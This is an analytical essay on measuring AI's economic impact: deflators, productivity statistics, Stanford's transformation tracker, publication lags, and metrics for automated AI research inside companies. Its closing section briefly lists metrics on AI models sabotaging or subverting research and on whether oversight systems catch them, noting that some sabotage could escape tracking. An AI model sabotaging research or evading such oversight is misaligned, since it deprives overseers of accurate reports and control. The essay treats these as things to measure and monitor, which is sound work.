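The index's most important assumption is that benchmark scores measure economic value. If a cheap new model matches an older one on a test but makes more mistakes in real work, its quality-adjusted price has fallen by less than the index shows. Many customers also use a stronger model than they need, so they aren't paying the price of the cheapest adequate model. The index can also understate the fall in prices, because it leaves out the value of a new model being able to do something for the first time.

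The conclusion that AI output is growing very fast doesn't depend on the exact adjustment. If the amount of useful inference a dollar buys had only doubled each year, instead of increasing 16-fold, output would still have grown almost fivefold.

The even split between training and inference comes from anecdotal reports, and it matters because the two grew at very different rates. Profit margins are also hard to observe, and they affect the result because the calculation compares the cost of producing inference with its selling price. If companies cut their prices from 1.5 to 1.2 times cost in a year, part of the price fall would come from thinner margins, and volume would have grown about 31-fold, not 39-fold. Korinek and McKelvey think margins were fairly stable. Their data on chip rents are also limited, so they hold the rent for each type of chip constant over time.

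### Whether mismeasurement could become large

Economists had a similar debate about the internet. Measured productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, and some suspected that official statistics were missing the value of digital goods. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) concluded that the mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown. The mismeasurement also didn't match the pattern of the slowdown across countries.

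Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion and agree that AI mismeasurement is probably too small today to alter headline figures much, but they argue that this could change. Better chips and free websites were useful only to the extent that people had time to use them, which limited their effect on the economy. AI may replace human labor, which would weaken this limit.

They also expect prices to behave differently once AI can do a person's whole job. Today each model competes mainly with slightly older models, so its price falls almost as fast as its quality rises, and revenue grows much more slowly than output. AI that can do the whole job would compete with that person's wage instead. Its price could then stop falling, and growth in AI production could begin to raise GDP, perhaps abruptly.

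This is a plausible argument about the future, but most firms using AI in the latest Census supplement said it only assisted with existing tasks. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in other roles.)

### Free services

When people use an AI service for free, national accounts have no household spending to deflate. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites early 2025 figures of about 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard plan and 400 million weekly users. About 96% of users therefore added nothing directly to measured household consumption, however useful they found it.

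Coyle and Poquiz describe several ways to fill the gap. Statisticians could count what it costs to serve free users, value the free version at the price of a similar paid one, or run experiments that offer people money to give up a service. If 100 million Americans would each need $20 a month to give up a free chatbot, its value to them would be $24 billion a year, or less than 0.1% of GDP.

GDP-B, a proposed supplement to GDP, would include such benefits from new and free goods. It would measure how much people benefit rather than how much the economy produces. Governments can't tax those benefits, and they don't pay anyone's wages. An estimate based on computing power may be more useful for detecting a takeoff, because free users' requests also need chips and electricity.

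BEA has done experimental work on free digital content. But the latest digital economy satellite account listed on its *Digital Economy* page came out in December 2023. Its data stop at the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release.

### Changes that input-output tables miss

Even perfect prices wouldn't show how companies reorganize their work. Nor would BEA's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with the steam engine. If such tables had existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the move from cottages to factories. Someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that move.

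A drug company might buy the same legal and accounting services as before while AI changes how its suppliers and its own researchers work. The tables would eventually show the results, but not the change in how people work. Coyle and Poquiz suggest collecting data on tasks, workers' time and how long production takes.

Some improvements could reduce measured output. If a free chatbot correctly tells a patient that a $100 appointment is unnecessary, the patient is better off but GDP is $100 lower, at least until the patient spends the money on something else. The economists Hulten and Nakamura call this *output-saving* technical change. Statisticians often value government services at cost, as they do data and in-house software, so measured output may fall when AI lets fewer staff do the same work.

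### The productivity J-curve

Companies often need to redesign their work before they benefit from a new technology. They retrain staff, organize their data and test new procedures. Brookings' *Counting AI* explains that accountants usually treat this effort as a running cost, although it creates something of lasting value. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, a pattern economists call the *J-curve*.

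A hypothetical firm has ten workers who produce $1,000 of output a day. In the first year, one of them stops serving customers and builds an AI system. In the second year, all ten serve customers with the system's help.

| | Before | Building the system | Using the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per day | $1,000 | $900 | $1,100 |
| Measured output per worker | $100 | $90 | $110 |
| Output per worker, counting the system as an investment | $100 | $100 | $110 |

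The official figure falls by 10% and then rises by 22%, while the true increase is 10%. During an economy-wide buildup, the statistics would look worst while companies were preparing for large gains.

The J-curve makes weak productivity data hard to interpret, since weak growth could mean that companies are preparing for gains or that AI isn't helping much. To tell which, economists would need separate evidence on how much companies are spending on reorganization, which the accounts don't record.

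### AI and industry prices

If AI makes an industry more productive, competition should force its companies to pass on some of the savings. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, looked for this in BEA's data on 61 industries. Their method uses the following relationship:

Growth in an industry's prices = growth in its input prices, weighted by cost share − growth in its productivity

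A company that pays the same for its inputs and still charges less must be using them more efficiently. Highfill and Samuels compared the quarter of industries that use AI most with the rest, before and after 2022, as they had in their earlier paper on productivity. They estimated that, relative to other industries, prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2% a year more slowly in 2022 and 2023 than earlier trends would have predicted. Labor's share of costs also fell in those industries, both for workers with degrees and for those without. The price results were similar when they selected industries by AI use in 2018.

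Highfill and Samuels say this doesn't show that AI lowered prices. Timing is a serious problem because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. Inflation was also unusually high in those two years and affected industries differently. Prices rose by an average of 5.6% a year in the less AI-intensive industries and 2.3% in the more AI-intensive ones, but a surge in energy and materials costs could produce a gap like that without AI. They call for data on each industry's AI spending and for AI deflators that hold quality constant, which would allow a more direct test.

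### Output per hour

Every quarter, BLS publishes the most closely watched productivity figure, an index of real output divided by an index of hours worked. The main series covers *nonfarm business*, which leaves out farms, general government, nonprofit organizations and private households. BEA supplies the output data, so any error in the deflators carries over into the productivity figure. BLS estimates hours mainly from its payroll survey, supplemented by the household survey.

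BLS published its first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 on November 5, 36 days after the quarter ended. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that estimate, an annual rate of 3.6%. On December 8, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 4.9%, the highest rate in six years, almost entirely because BEA had revised output upward.

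Quarterly productivity figures fluctuate too much to show a trend. Quartz (2026) reports that productivity grew at a rate of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, revised down from a first estimate of 0.8%. Over the four quarters to the third quarter, it grew by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019, it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore recovered from a weak period but is close to its long-run average.

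Some revisions arrive much later. In early 2026, BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The output estimates didn't change, so measured productivity rose. The cause was presumably the benchmark revision that removed nearly 900,000 jobs from the payroll estimates. Anyone looking for signs of AI in the 2024 data would have waited well over a year for the corrected figures.

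Coyle and Poquiz recommend watching labor's share of output, which is in the same release, because automation can move income from workers to the owners of capital. The share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Although this is consistent with an effect from AI, the share was falling long before companies used AI widely.

### Total factor productivity

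Output per hour rises whenever workers get more equipment, even if nobody finds a better way to use it. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) removes this effect by dividing output by a combined index of labor and capital. In terms of growth:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − growth in combined inputs

In 2025, output grew by 2.6% and combined inputs by 1.7%, so TFP grew by 0.8% after rounding, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). BLS also breaks down growth in output per hour, in percentage points:

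| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in workers' age, education and sex | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Output per hour, total | 3.0 | 2.2 |

TFP growth nearly halved in a year when AI spending more than doubled. This is only weak evidence against a large AI effect by 2025, because TFP growth varies widely from year to year. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series shows growth of 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022 and 1.6% in 2023. The pandemic explains much of that variation, but an AI effect of half a percentage point would be hard to see even in calmer years.

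The figures are also slow to appear and provisional. BLS released the 2025 estimate on March 19, 2026, using six broad types of capital instead of the usual 90. BLS's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised the estimate of 2024 TFP growth for private business by 0.2 percentage points, nine months after BLS published the original figures in March 2025.

Neither measure can show that AI caused a change. TFP is the growth left after subtracting inputs, and BLS describes it as the joint result of new technology, greater efficiency, economies of scale, the movement of resources between companies and other factors. It also includes measurement errors.

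AI's effects also appear in more than one row of the table. New data centers count as capital, so the output they generate may appear in the first row rather than in TFP. If companies hire fewer beginners because of AI, the average worker becomes older and more experienced, which raises the figure in the second row.

Industry figures help a little in attributing productivity changes to AI, because its effects should be largest where companies use it most. BLS published total factor productivity for 2025 by industry on November 20, 2026, almost 11 months after the year ended. It rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, according to Targeted News Service, and it rose most in wholesale trade, which isn't known as one of the heaviest users of AI.

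## Stanford's statistical test for an economic transformation

Productivity, investment and labor's share of income can each move for reasons unrelated to AI, so a change in any one of them is weak evidence of an economic transformation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 such series together and scores each by how far it has moved from its history. On July 1, 2026, two showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The Lab doesn't consider this decisive, and its caution is justified because trends that began long before modern AI could produce several of the positive scores.

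### Nordhaus's economic singularity

The tracker builds on Nordhaus (2021), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* An economic singularity is a point after which improvements in information technology and AI make economic growth keep accelerating. Nordhaus tentatively concluded that it was not near. An earlier draft with the same title, Nordhaus (2017), sets out a model and six tests.

Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily speed up growth, because production also needs labor, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily *information capital*, such as computers and software, can replace these other inputs. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, companies respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that its share of their costs rises. If it is below 1, that share falls, and the inputs that improve slowly limit growth.

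In the model, capital and labor are the only inputs, and all technological progress makes capital more productive:

Output growth = α × (growth in capital + growth in capital's productivity) + (1 − α) × growth in labor

Here α is capital's share of income. While α is low, a workforce that hardly grows limits output. As α approaches 1, output depends almost entirely on capital, which the economy can keep producing. Because more output pays for more capital, and each unit of capital also keeps improving, growth accelerates without limit. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labor, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth stayed moderate for decades and became explosive after about 70 years.

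| Nordhaus's test | Why it should be positive | Result in the 2017 draft | In Stanford's tracker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1 | Capital can take over from labor | Ambiguous; close to 1 | No |
| Rising productivity growth | Output grows faster than labor | Negative; growth peaked in the 1950s | Yes |
| Rising capital share of income | Capital does more of the production | Positive | Yes |
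| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Information capital accumulates ever faster | Negative; the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | No |
| Rising information share of the capital stock | Information capital improves fastest | Positive | Yes |
| Productivity growth missing from official accounts | Bad measurement could hide an acceleration | Negative | No |

For the last test, Nordhaus looked at industries outside information technology. If they were buying computers that had improved more than the statistics recorded, their measured productivity should have grown quickly. Up to 2014, it had not done so across a broad range of industries.

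Even the positive results were weak. Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year. In the simulation, growth passed that rate when capital's share of income passed 80%. If the US share keeps rising at its recent pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

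### From six indicators to twelve

Stanford launched its version of the test on June 10, 2026, as the Takeoff Tracker, alongside the Canaries Dashboard of payroll data. The tracker has since been renamed the Transformation Tracker. Its page originally described a shift toward production by capital that leads to explosive growth, and now describes a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The indicators and scoring rules are the same.

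The Lab left out three of Nordhaus's tests. Timely estimates of the elasticity of substitution are difficult to maintain and interpret. Nobody regularly publishes estimates of the productivity growth that official accounts miss. The Lab plans to add a measure of this growth from its work on GDP-B, a proposed supplement to GDP that values free goods.

The capital-output ratio has a different problem, because a transformation could push it either way. Companies might build many data centers before output rises much, which would increase the ratio. Later, each unit of capital might produce far more, which would reduce it.

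The Lab divided some of Nordhaus's remaining tests into several series and added others.

| Indicator | Why a transformation should raise it | Score, July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Labor no longer limits production | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | The economy produces more from the same inputs | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Output rises while hours of work stay flat or fall | Neutral |
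| Ten-year real interest rate | Capital earns more, and people who expect to be richer save less | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Capital replaces labor | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Less labor goes into making computers and their parts | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest sector | Some supply chain needs almost no labor | Neutral |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Production needs more chips and computers | Mild |
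| Software as a share of software and R&D assets | Software becomes more important | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Intellectual property becomes more important | Strong |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | More machines need more energy | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Data centers need more power | Mild |

At launch, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab scored two indicators as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral. It later changed only one score, moving the real interest rate from neutral to mild.

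Interest rates are also the most debatable indicator. The Lab expects them to rise in a transformation, but Nordhaus predicted in the draft that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. If uncertainty about direction is a good reason to leave out the capital-output ratio, it also weakens the case for including interest rates. Government borrowing and central bank policy affect interest rates too.

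The three growth indicators are the most direct measures of a transformation, and all are neutral. Most of the positive scores concern the kinds of capital companies own and who receives the income. An investment boom that has so far had little effect on production could produce a similar pattern.

### The network-adjusted capital share

An industry can employ very few people and still depend on many workers at its suppliers. The *network-adjusted private capital share* accounts for this by measuring the fraction of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital rather than labor across the entire supply chain.

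Suppose a server sells for $100. Its maker buys $60 of chips, and the chip company buys $20 of materials.

| Company | Sales | Purchases from suppliers | Wages | Income to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | $100 | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Chip company | $60 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Materials company | $20 | $0 | $12 | $8 |
| Total | – | – | $32 | $68 |

The network-adjusted share is 68%. For products with many suppliers, the same calculation is:

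Network-adjusted share = capital's direct share of the price + Σ (each input's share of the price × that input's own network-adjusted share)

For the chips, this is 50% + (1/3 × 40%), or about 63.3%. For the server, it is 30% + (60% × 63.3%), which again gives 68%.

If the server maker replaced all its workers with robots and its total costs stayed the same, capital would receive all of the company's own value added. The network-adjusted share would rise only to 78%, because people would still be making the chips and materials. A network-adjusted share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and everything needed to produce it, without human labor. The Lab calls this a full self-replication loop. It tracks electronics because computers would be central to such a loop. It also tracks the sector with the highest share, because the loop could begin outside electronics.

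Neither series suggests that one is forming. The electronics share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share is below its peak from earlier this century. This is useful evidence against widespread automation of production, but capital income includes profits as well as payments for machines. A chip company with little competition could increase the measure by raising its prices, without automating anything.

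### How the test works

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab applies the same procedure to every indicator.

1. It converts shares to *logits*, the logarithm of s ÷ (1 − s) for a share s. A share can't exceed 100%, but its logit has no upper limit. A rise from 90% to 95% therefore counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%.
2. It fits a straight line to the data through 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for *autocorrelated errors*, which means that an unusually high value tends to be followed by another.
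3. It uses the fitted model to simulate many artificial histories, then fits the model again to each one. The results differ, which shows how uncertain a trend estimated from about 23 years of data is.
4. From each refitted model, it simulates values for the years after 2019. It centers them on the trend line's level in 2010 and doesn't extend the trend beyond that year.
5. It compares the latest one-year average of the real data with one-year averages of the simulated values.

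The score depends on where the real average falls among the simulated ones.

| Position among the simulations | Score |
|---|---|
| 20th percentile or lower | Contradictory |
| Between the 20th and 80th | Neutral |
| 80th to just below the 95th | Mild |
| 95th or higher | Strong |

Ending the fit in 2019 keeps both the pandemic and the AI boom out of the baseline. But the simulations then include only shocks like those of 1997 to 2019, so lasting effects of the pandemic could look like evidence of a transformation.

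The cutoffs also let small movements change an indicator's label. When the interest rate score went from neutral to mild, the Lab still described rates as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution." Publishing each indicator's percentile would show whether it had barely crossed a cutoff.

### Positive scores by chance

If an indicator is still fluctuating around its 2010 level as the model predicts, it has a 15% chance of a mild score and a 5% chance of a strong one. On average, 2.4 of 12 unchanged indicators would score mild or strong, and another 2.4 would be contradictory. In July, six indicators scored mild or strong and none were contradictory.

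If the indicators were independent, the chance of six or more positive scores would be about 2%. They aren't, because output growth feeds directly into labor productivity growth, and three indicators describe the same stock of business assets. When indicators move together, unusually high counts become more likely.

| Assumption about 12 unchanged indicators | Chance of six or more positive scores |
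|---|---|
| All independent | 2% |
| Six pairs, with identical scores within each pair | 10% |
| Four groups of three, with identical scores within each group | 18% |

The true figure is hard to know without the underlying data, but six positive scores are less surprising than they first appear. The Lab gives no formula for combining the scores, so its overall verdict is a matter of judgment. Simulating all 12 series together, with their usual correlations, would show how often a given total occurs by chance.

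Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false signal. If annual readings were independent, an unchanged indicator would have a 23% chance of reaching a strong score at least once in five years. A strong score that persists is therefore better evidence of change than one that appears briefly.

### Old trends that count as evidence

These calculations assume that the indicators have no trend. Because the Lab centers its simulations on 2010, an indicator that has been rising steadily since the 1990s can score strong simply by continuing to rise.

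Suppose an indicator rises by 0.1 points a year, and its one-year average fluctuates around that trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ignoring uncertainty about the trend, its chance of a strong score is 26% in 2020, 48% in 2026 and 83% in 2036, even though the trend and the size of the fluctuations stay the same. If four of the 12 indicators had trends like this and the other eight had no trend, the expected result in 2026 would be 4.7 positive scores, including 2.3 strong ones, which is close to the actual result.

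The Lab chose this baseline deliberately because it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. It also wants indicators that were falling before 2019 to recover before they count in favor of a transformation. The information share of business equipment, for example, fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only recently returned to its level of the early 2000s. The rule is defensible because decades of computerization could be the early part of the same process, which a baseline that extended every trend would treat as normal.

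But the Lab says both series with strong scores are continuing their historical upward trends. The scores are evidence that a long shift toward capital and software has continued, not that AI has accelerated it. BLS's figure for labor's share implies that capital's share of nonfarm business output was about 47.3% in the third quarter of 2026. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096, close to the original projection. A second score, measuring each series against its extended historical trend, would show whether the shift has accelerated.

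### A jump in growth from 2% to 6%

Averaging over a year removes much of the noise in quarterly data but delays detection of a real change. Suppose annualized growth jumps from 2% to 6% on January 1 and stays there. If the one-year average normally varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the cutoff is about 3.3% for mild evidence and 4.5% for strong evidence.

| Latest quarter in the data | Growth that quarter | One-year average | First published | Score |
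|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 6% | 3% | About April 30 | Neutral |
| April–June | 6% | 4% | About July 30 | Mild |
| July–September | 6% | 5% | About October 30 | Strong |
| October–December | 6% | 6% | About January 30 | Strong |

If growth tripled overnight, the indicator would take seven months to reach a score of "mild" and ten to reach "strong". Waiting for the tracker's next monthly update could add a few weeks.

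Using single quarters wouldn't necessarily be better. If quarters are independent, one quarter's growth has twice the standard deviation of a four-quarter average, which raises the cutoffs to about 4.5% and 6.9%. A reading of 6% would then count as mild in April but never as strong.

Gradual acceleration takes longer to detect. If growth rose by half a percentage point every quarter, starting from 2%, the same test would give a mild score after about 16 months and a strong one after about 22 months, when growth would already be 5.5%.

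### Annual data in a monthly tracker

The tracker is updated every month, but many of its sources aren't. The three indicators of business assets use BEA's estimates of the capital stock, which come out once a year, normally in the fall. Three of the six positive scores therefore probably described assets at the end of 2024. If companies began replacing ordinary equipment with AI servers in January 2026, the change would first appear in the estimate for the end of that year, which BEA would normally publish in the fall of 2027.

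A stock also changes slowly because it includes everything companies bought in earlier years and still use. Investment, which measures only new purchases, would react sooner but fluctuate more.

Interest rates are available every trading day and energy data every month, so these indicators can change between the annual releases. An unchanged score for business assets between those releases may only mean that no new data have arrived.

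### Direct effects or earlier signs

The Lab chose direct measures of economic impact because a real transformation must eventually appear in them. It left out signs that might move sooner, such as AI capabilities or the pace of research inside AI companies, because it considers them more speculative.

The history of computing supports that choice. According to Nordhaus, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Treating that decline as a warning of explosive growth would have meant decades of false alarms, while productivity growth mostly slowed. The direct measures also have long histories, so the Lab can estimate how much they normally vary, but there is no comparable record for the capabilities of AI agents.

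The tests take time, so they may give little warning of a fast transformation. Nordhaus expected them to give early warning, and in his simulation they would, because the transition is slow and capital's share rises for decades before growth reaches 20%. If the change took only a few years, capital's share, productivity and output could all begin to rise within the same few data releases. The real interest rate might move earlier, because it depends partly on what investors expect, but only if they saw the transformation coming.

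## How a fast takeoff could escape the data

A takeoff that began with research inside an AI company could run for months before customers, employers or statisticians could notice it, while one that began with customers would show up much sooner. Two calendars for a hypothetical takeoff, based on the publication lags of the main US series, show how large the difference could be.

### A takeoff that starts inside one company

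Suppose that on January 1, 2027, AI takes over nearly all the research at one American AI company. For six months the company keeps its new models to itself. It does only one thing that outsiders could measure, which is to buy an extra $10 billion of servers each quarter. On July 1 it puts its best model on sale, and from that day:

- The share of businesses using AI rises by one percentage point every two weeks, about three times the pace of 2026.
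- Employers hire fewer beginners. Among 5 million young workers in exposed jobs, employment falls by an extra 1% a month, or about 50,000 jobs.
- Annualized GDP growth, which had been 2%, rises by half a point every quarter.

The last column of the table shows how much the company's software would have improved by the time each signal was clear. It uses the illustration by Chan, Winter and colleagues, in which software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and later doublings take steadily less time.

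| Series | First figure that could include the takeoff | Figure that clears the noise | Software doublings by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in computers | April 30, 2027 | No date | – |
| Census Bureau's business survey | July 29, 2027 | August 26, 2027 | 2 |
| Household survey, young workers in exposed jobs | August 2027 | April 2028 | 6 |
| Payroll survey, all jobs | August 2027 | No date | – |
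| A developer's usage index | Late August 2027 | Only if it includes totals | – |
| ADP's Canaries Dashboard | September 2027 | November 2027 | 3 |
| GDP growth, one-year average | October 30, 2027 | October 30, 2028 (mild); April 30, 2029 (strong) | Beyond the model |
| Total factor productivity | March 2028 | March 2029 at the earliest | Beyond the model |

The business survey gives the first clear signal. Its rate dropped by 1.4 points for no obvious reason in early 2026, so a rise has to exceed the usual trend by more than that, which takes three survey rounds. The Canaries date is based on publication within two months and three months of extra decline, enough to stand out from a gap that normally widens by about 0.4 points a month. The household survey has a much smaller sample, so the fall in young people's employment has to reach about 7.5% to be clear.

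The GDP dates use the one-year test from Stanford's tracker. In the illustration, doubling times get so short that software quality becomes infinite in late July 2028, three months before GDP growth would count as even mild evidence. A real company would run into limits that the illustration leaves out, so the column is a rough upper bound.

Two series, investment and payrolls, never give a clear signal. US companies already invest about $210 billion a quarter in data centers and equipment, and another $10 billion would look like more of the same boom. The missing 50,000 jobs a month are less than half the smallest monthly change the payroll survey can detect. Over a year they would total 600,000, still less than the nearly 900,000 jobs the latest benchmark revision removed.

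Someone who followed every series in the table would see no change in the first half of 2027 except a slightly larger investment boom.

### The same takeoff, starting with customers

Now suppose an ordinary model, already on sale, suddenly becomes popular. The same effects on businesses, young workers and GDP begin on January 1, but research inside the AI companies speeds up only later, once the new revenue pays for it.

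| Series | First figure that could include the takeoff | Figure that clears the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | January 28, 2027 | February 25, 2027 |
| Household survey, young workers in exposed jobs | February 2027 | October 2027 |
| Payroll survey, all jobs | February 2027 | No date |
| A developer's usage index | Late February 2027 | Only if it includes totals |
| ADP's Canaries Dashboard | March 2027 | May 2027 |
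| GDP growth, one-year average | April 30, 2027 | April 30, 2028 (mild); October 30, 2028 (strong) |
| Total factor productivity | March 2028 | March 2029 at the earliest |

The business survey now gives a clear signal 55 days after the takeoff begins, compared with 237 days when the takeoff begins inside a company. The signal also comes before the research loop starts. The productivity dates are the same in both calendars, because an annual figure can't distinguish a January start from a July one until the effect is large enough.

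Both calendars are optimistic about the statistics because they assume that effects build steadily, the government doesn't shut down, and the reader has already decided what would count as a signal. They also don't show what caused a change. Faster adoption in August 2027 could result from a takeoff or from a successful advertising campaign.

### Research that nobody sells

When a customer pays for AI, the sale records what the buyer thought it was worth, but there is no sale when a company's own model designs an experiment for its next model. The national accounts therefore have to value that research at what it cost. Server purchases count as investment, electricity counts as an input, and the researchers' wages appear in payroll data, but none of these shows how much research the company produced.

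A hypothetical company that rents its computing power and records everything as R&D illustrates the problem. The figures are in millions of dollars per quarter, except in the last two rows.

| | People do the research | AI does it, and the staff stay | AI does it, and half the staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Computing, including electricity | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
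| R&D investment in GDP | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,350 |
| Computing's share of research spending | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Improvements to the model | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Research output has quadrupled in both the second and third columns. In the second, every statistic is unchanged. In the third, measured investment has fallen by about 10%, so the accounts would show the company doing less research.

The company could even make the economy look weaker. If it took chips away from paying customers to run more AI researchers, its sales would fall just as the research sped up.

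An increase in research eventually shows up in the accounts, when customers buy the resulting model. But those sales also reflect prices, competition and other factors, and when they happen depends on when the company chose to release the model.

### Unreleased models and other gaps

The choice of release date alone creates a large gap in the data. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published charts of its models' progress that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic can buy or test these models, so they affect the economy only through whatever work they do for the company.

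Leaving out internal models changes how fast AI appears to be improving. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise steady pace. With the internal models included, recent progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before.

The calendars also assumed that a takeoff would bring in businesses new to AI. If it came entirely from firms that already use AI increasing their use 50-fold, the Census Bureau's yes-or-no question would miss it, and the earliest clear signal would come in November 2027 instead of August.

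Spending data would help only a little, since a customer who buys ten times as much AI at a tenth of the price spends the same amount. Competition can also keep prices well below what the work is worth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects that if price and value differ, price will be the lower of the two, because competition from open-source models is so fierce.

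American statistics also miss much of what happens to work done abroad. Suppose a US bank cancels a $10 million contract with a call center in Manila and pays an American AI company $2 million instead. If the bank's own sales don't change, US GDP rises by $10 million, because the bank has stopped importing the service. No American loses a job, and the layoffs appear in Philippine statistics, if anywhere. A company could also move its research to a foreign data center, and the servers would count as another country's investment.

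Even at home, a drop in hiring can come long before any layoffs, as in the ADP data. If 20% of a firm's workers leave each year and it stops replacing them, it shrinks by more than 1.5% a month without layoffs or new unemployment claims. Young people who would have taken those jobs may stay in education, and the unemployment rate doesn't count them unless they are looking for work.

The AI companies' own staffing might be just as slow to change. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Builds AI* that in a fast transition, companies could sideline their researchers before hiring and firing changed.

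### What companies could measure

That report came from a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Its participants included leading AI researchers, forecasters and government officials. One of them, an employee of a leading AI company, had used internal tools to make around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone.

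Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Since full automation requires all four, outsiders might see little evidence of progress on those two until shortly before it happened. Records of real use inside companies would be more realistic than benchmarks, but they show only what has already happened.

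Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, turned this kind of list into 14 metrics.

| Type | Metrics | Main weakness as a sign of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; scores of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight systems catch a model told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; the yearly fall in computing needed for a given performance | Tests are tidier than real research, and models soon reach the top score |
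| Staff surveys | Self-reported productivity gains; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | People misjudge their own gains |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies would have to build the tracking systems, and some defects and sabotage would escape them |
| Organization | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing is divided among activities; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Funding, strategy and the job market also affect these |

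The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year, and the rate of that fall comes closest to measuring research output, which is missing from the invented company's accounts. If the rate rises and stays higher, research is producing more. But the rate doesn't show whether AI, better data or larger experiments caused the change.

Computing's share of spending is easier to calculate than the division of computing among activities, but less useful. In the invented company, the share stayed at 81% while AI took over the research, and changed only when people left. The division among activities would have changed at once, because the AI systems doing the research need some of the chips to run. Headcount could also mislead. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable just before full automation, so a company might hire more researchers as it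 got closer.

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish measures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

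Nobody has settled how to act on such numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no clear cutoff for excessive risk in the 14 metrics. Without one, a company could publish every metric throughout a takeoff and still argue that none had reached a worrying level.

### Loss curves, code and staff surveys

The companies have recently released another measure, *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a language model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and follow instructions. A lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026 OpenAI published the figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven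 times as fast.

Outsiders learned of this acceleration about nine months after it began, which is longer than BEA takes to publish three estimates of a quarter's GDP. The evidence is also thin, because a handful of models determine the steeper line and the test text came from OpenAI's own code.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's loss curve. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development. Loss doesn't depend on later training, so a company could make its models much better at research without changing the loss.

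Counting code is no easier. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that if each line is as useful as before, researchers' output more than doubled under every standard economic model Kwa tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and AI-generated code may well be wordier than human code.

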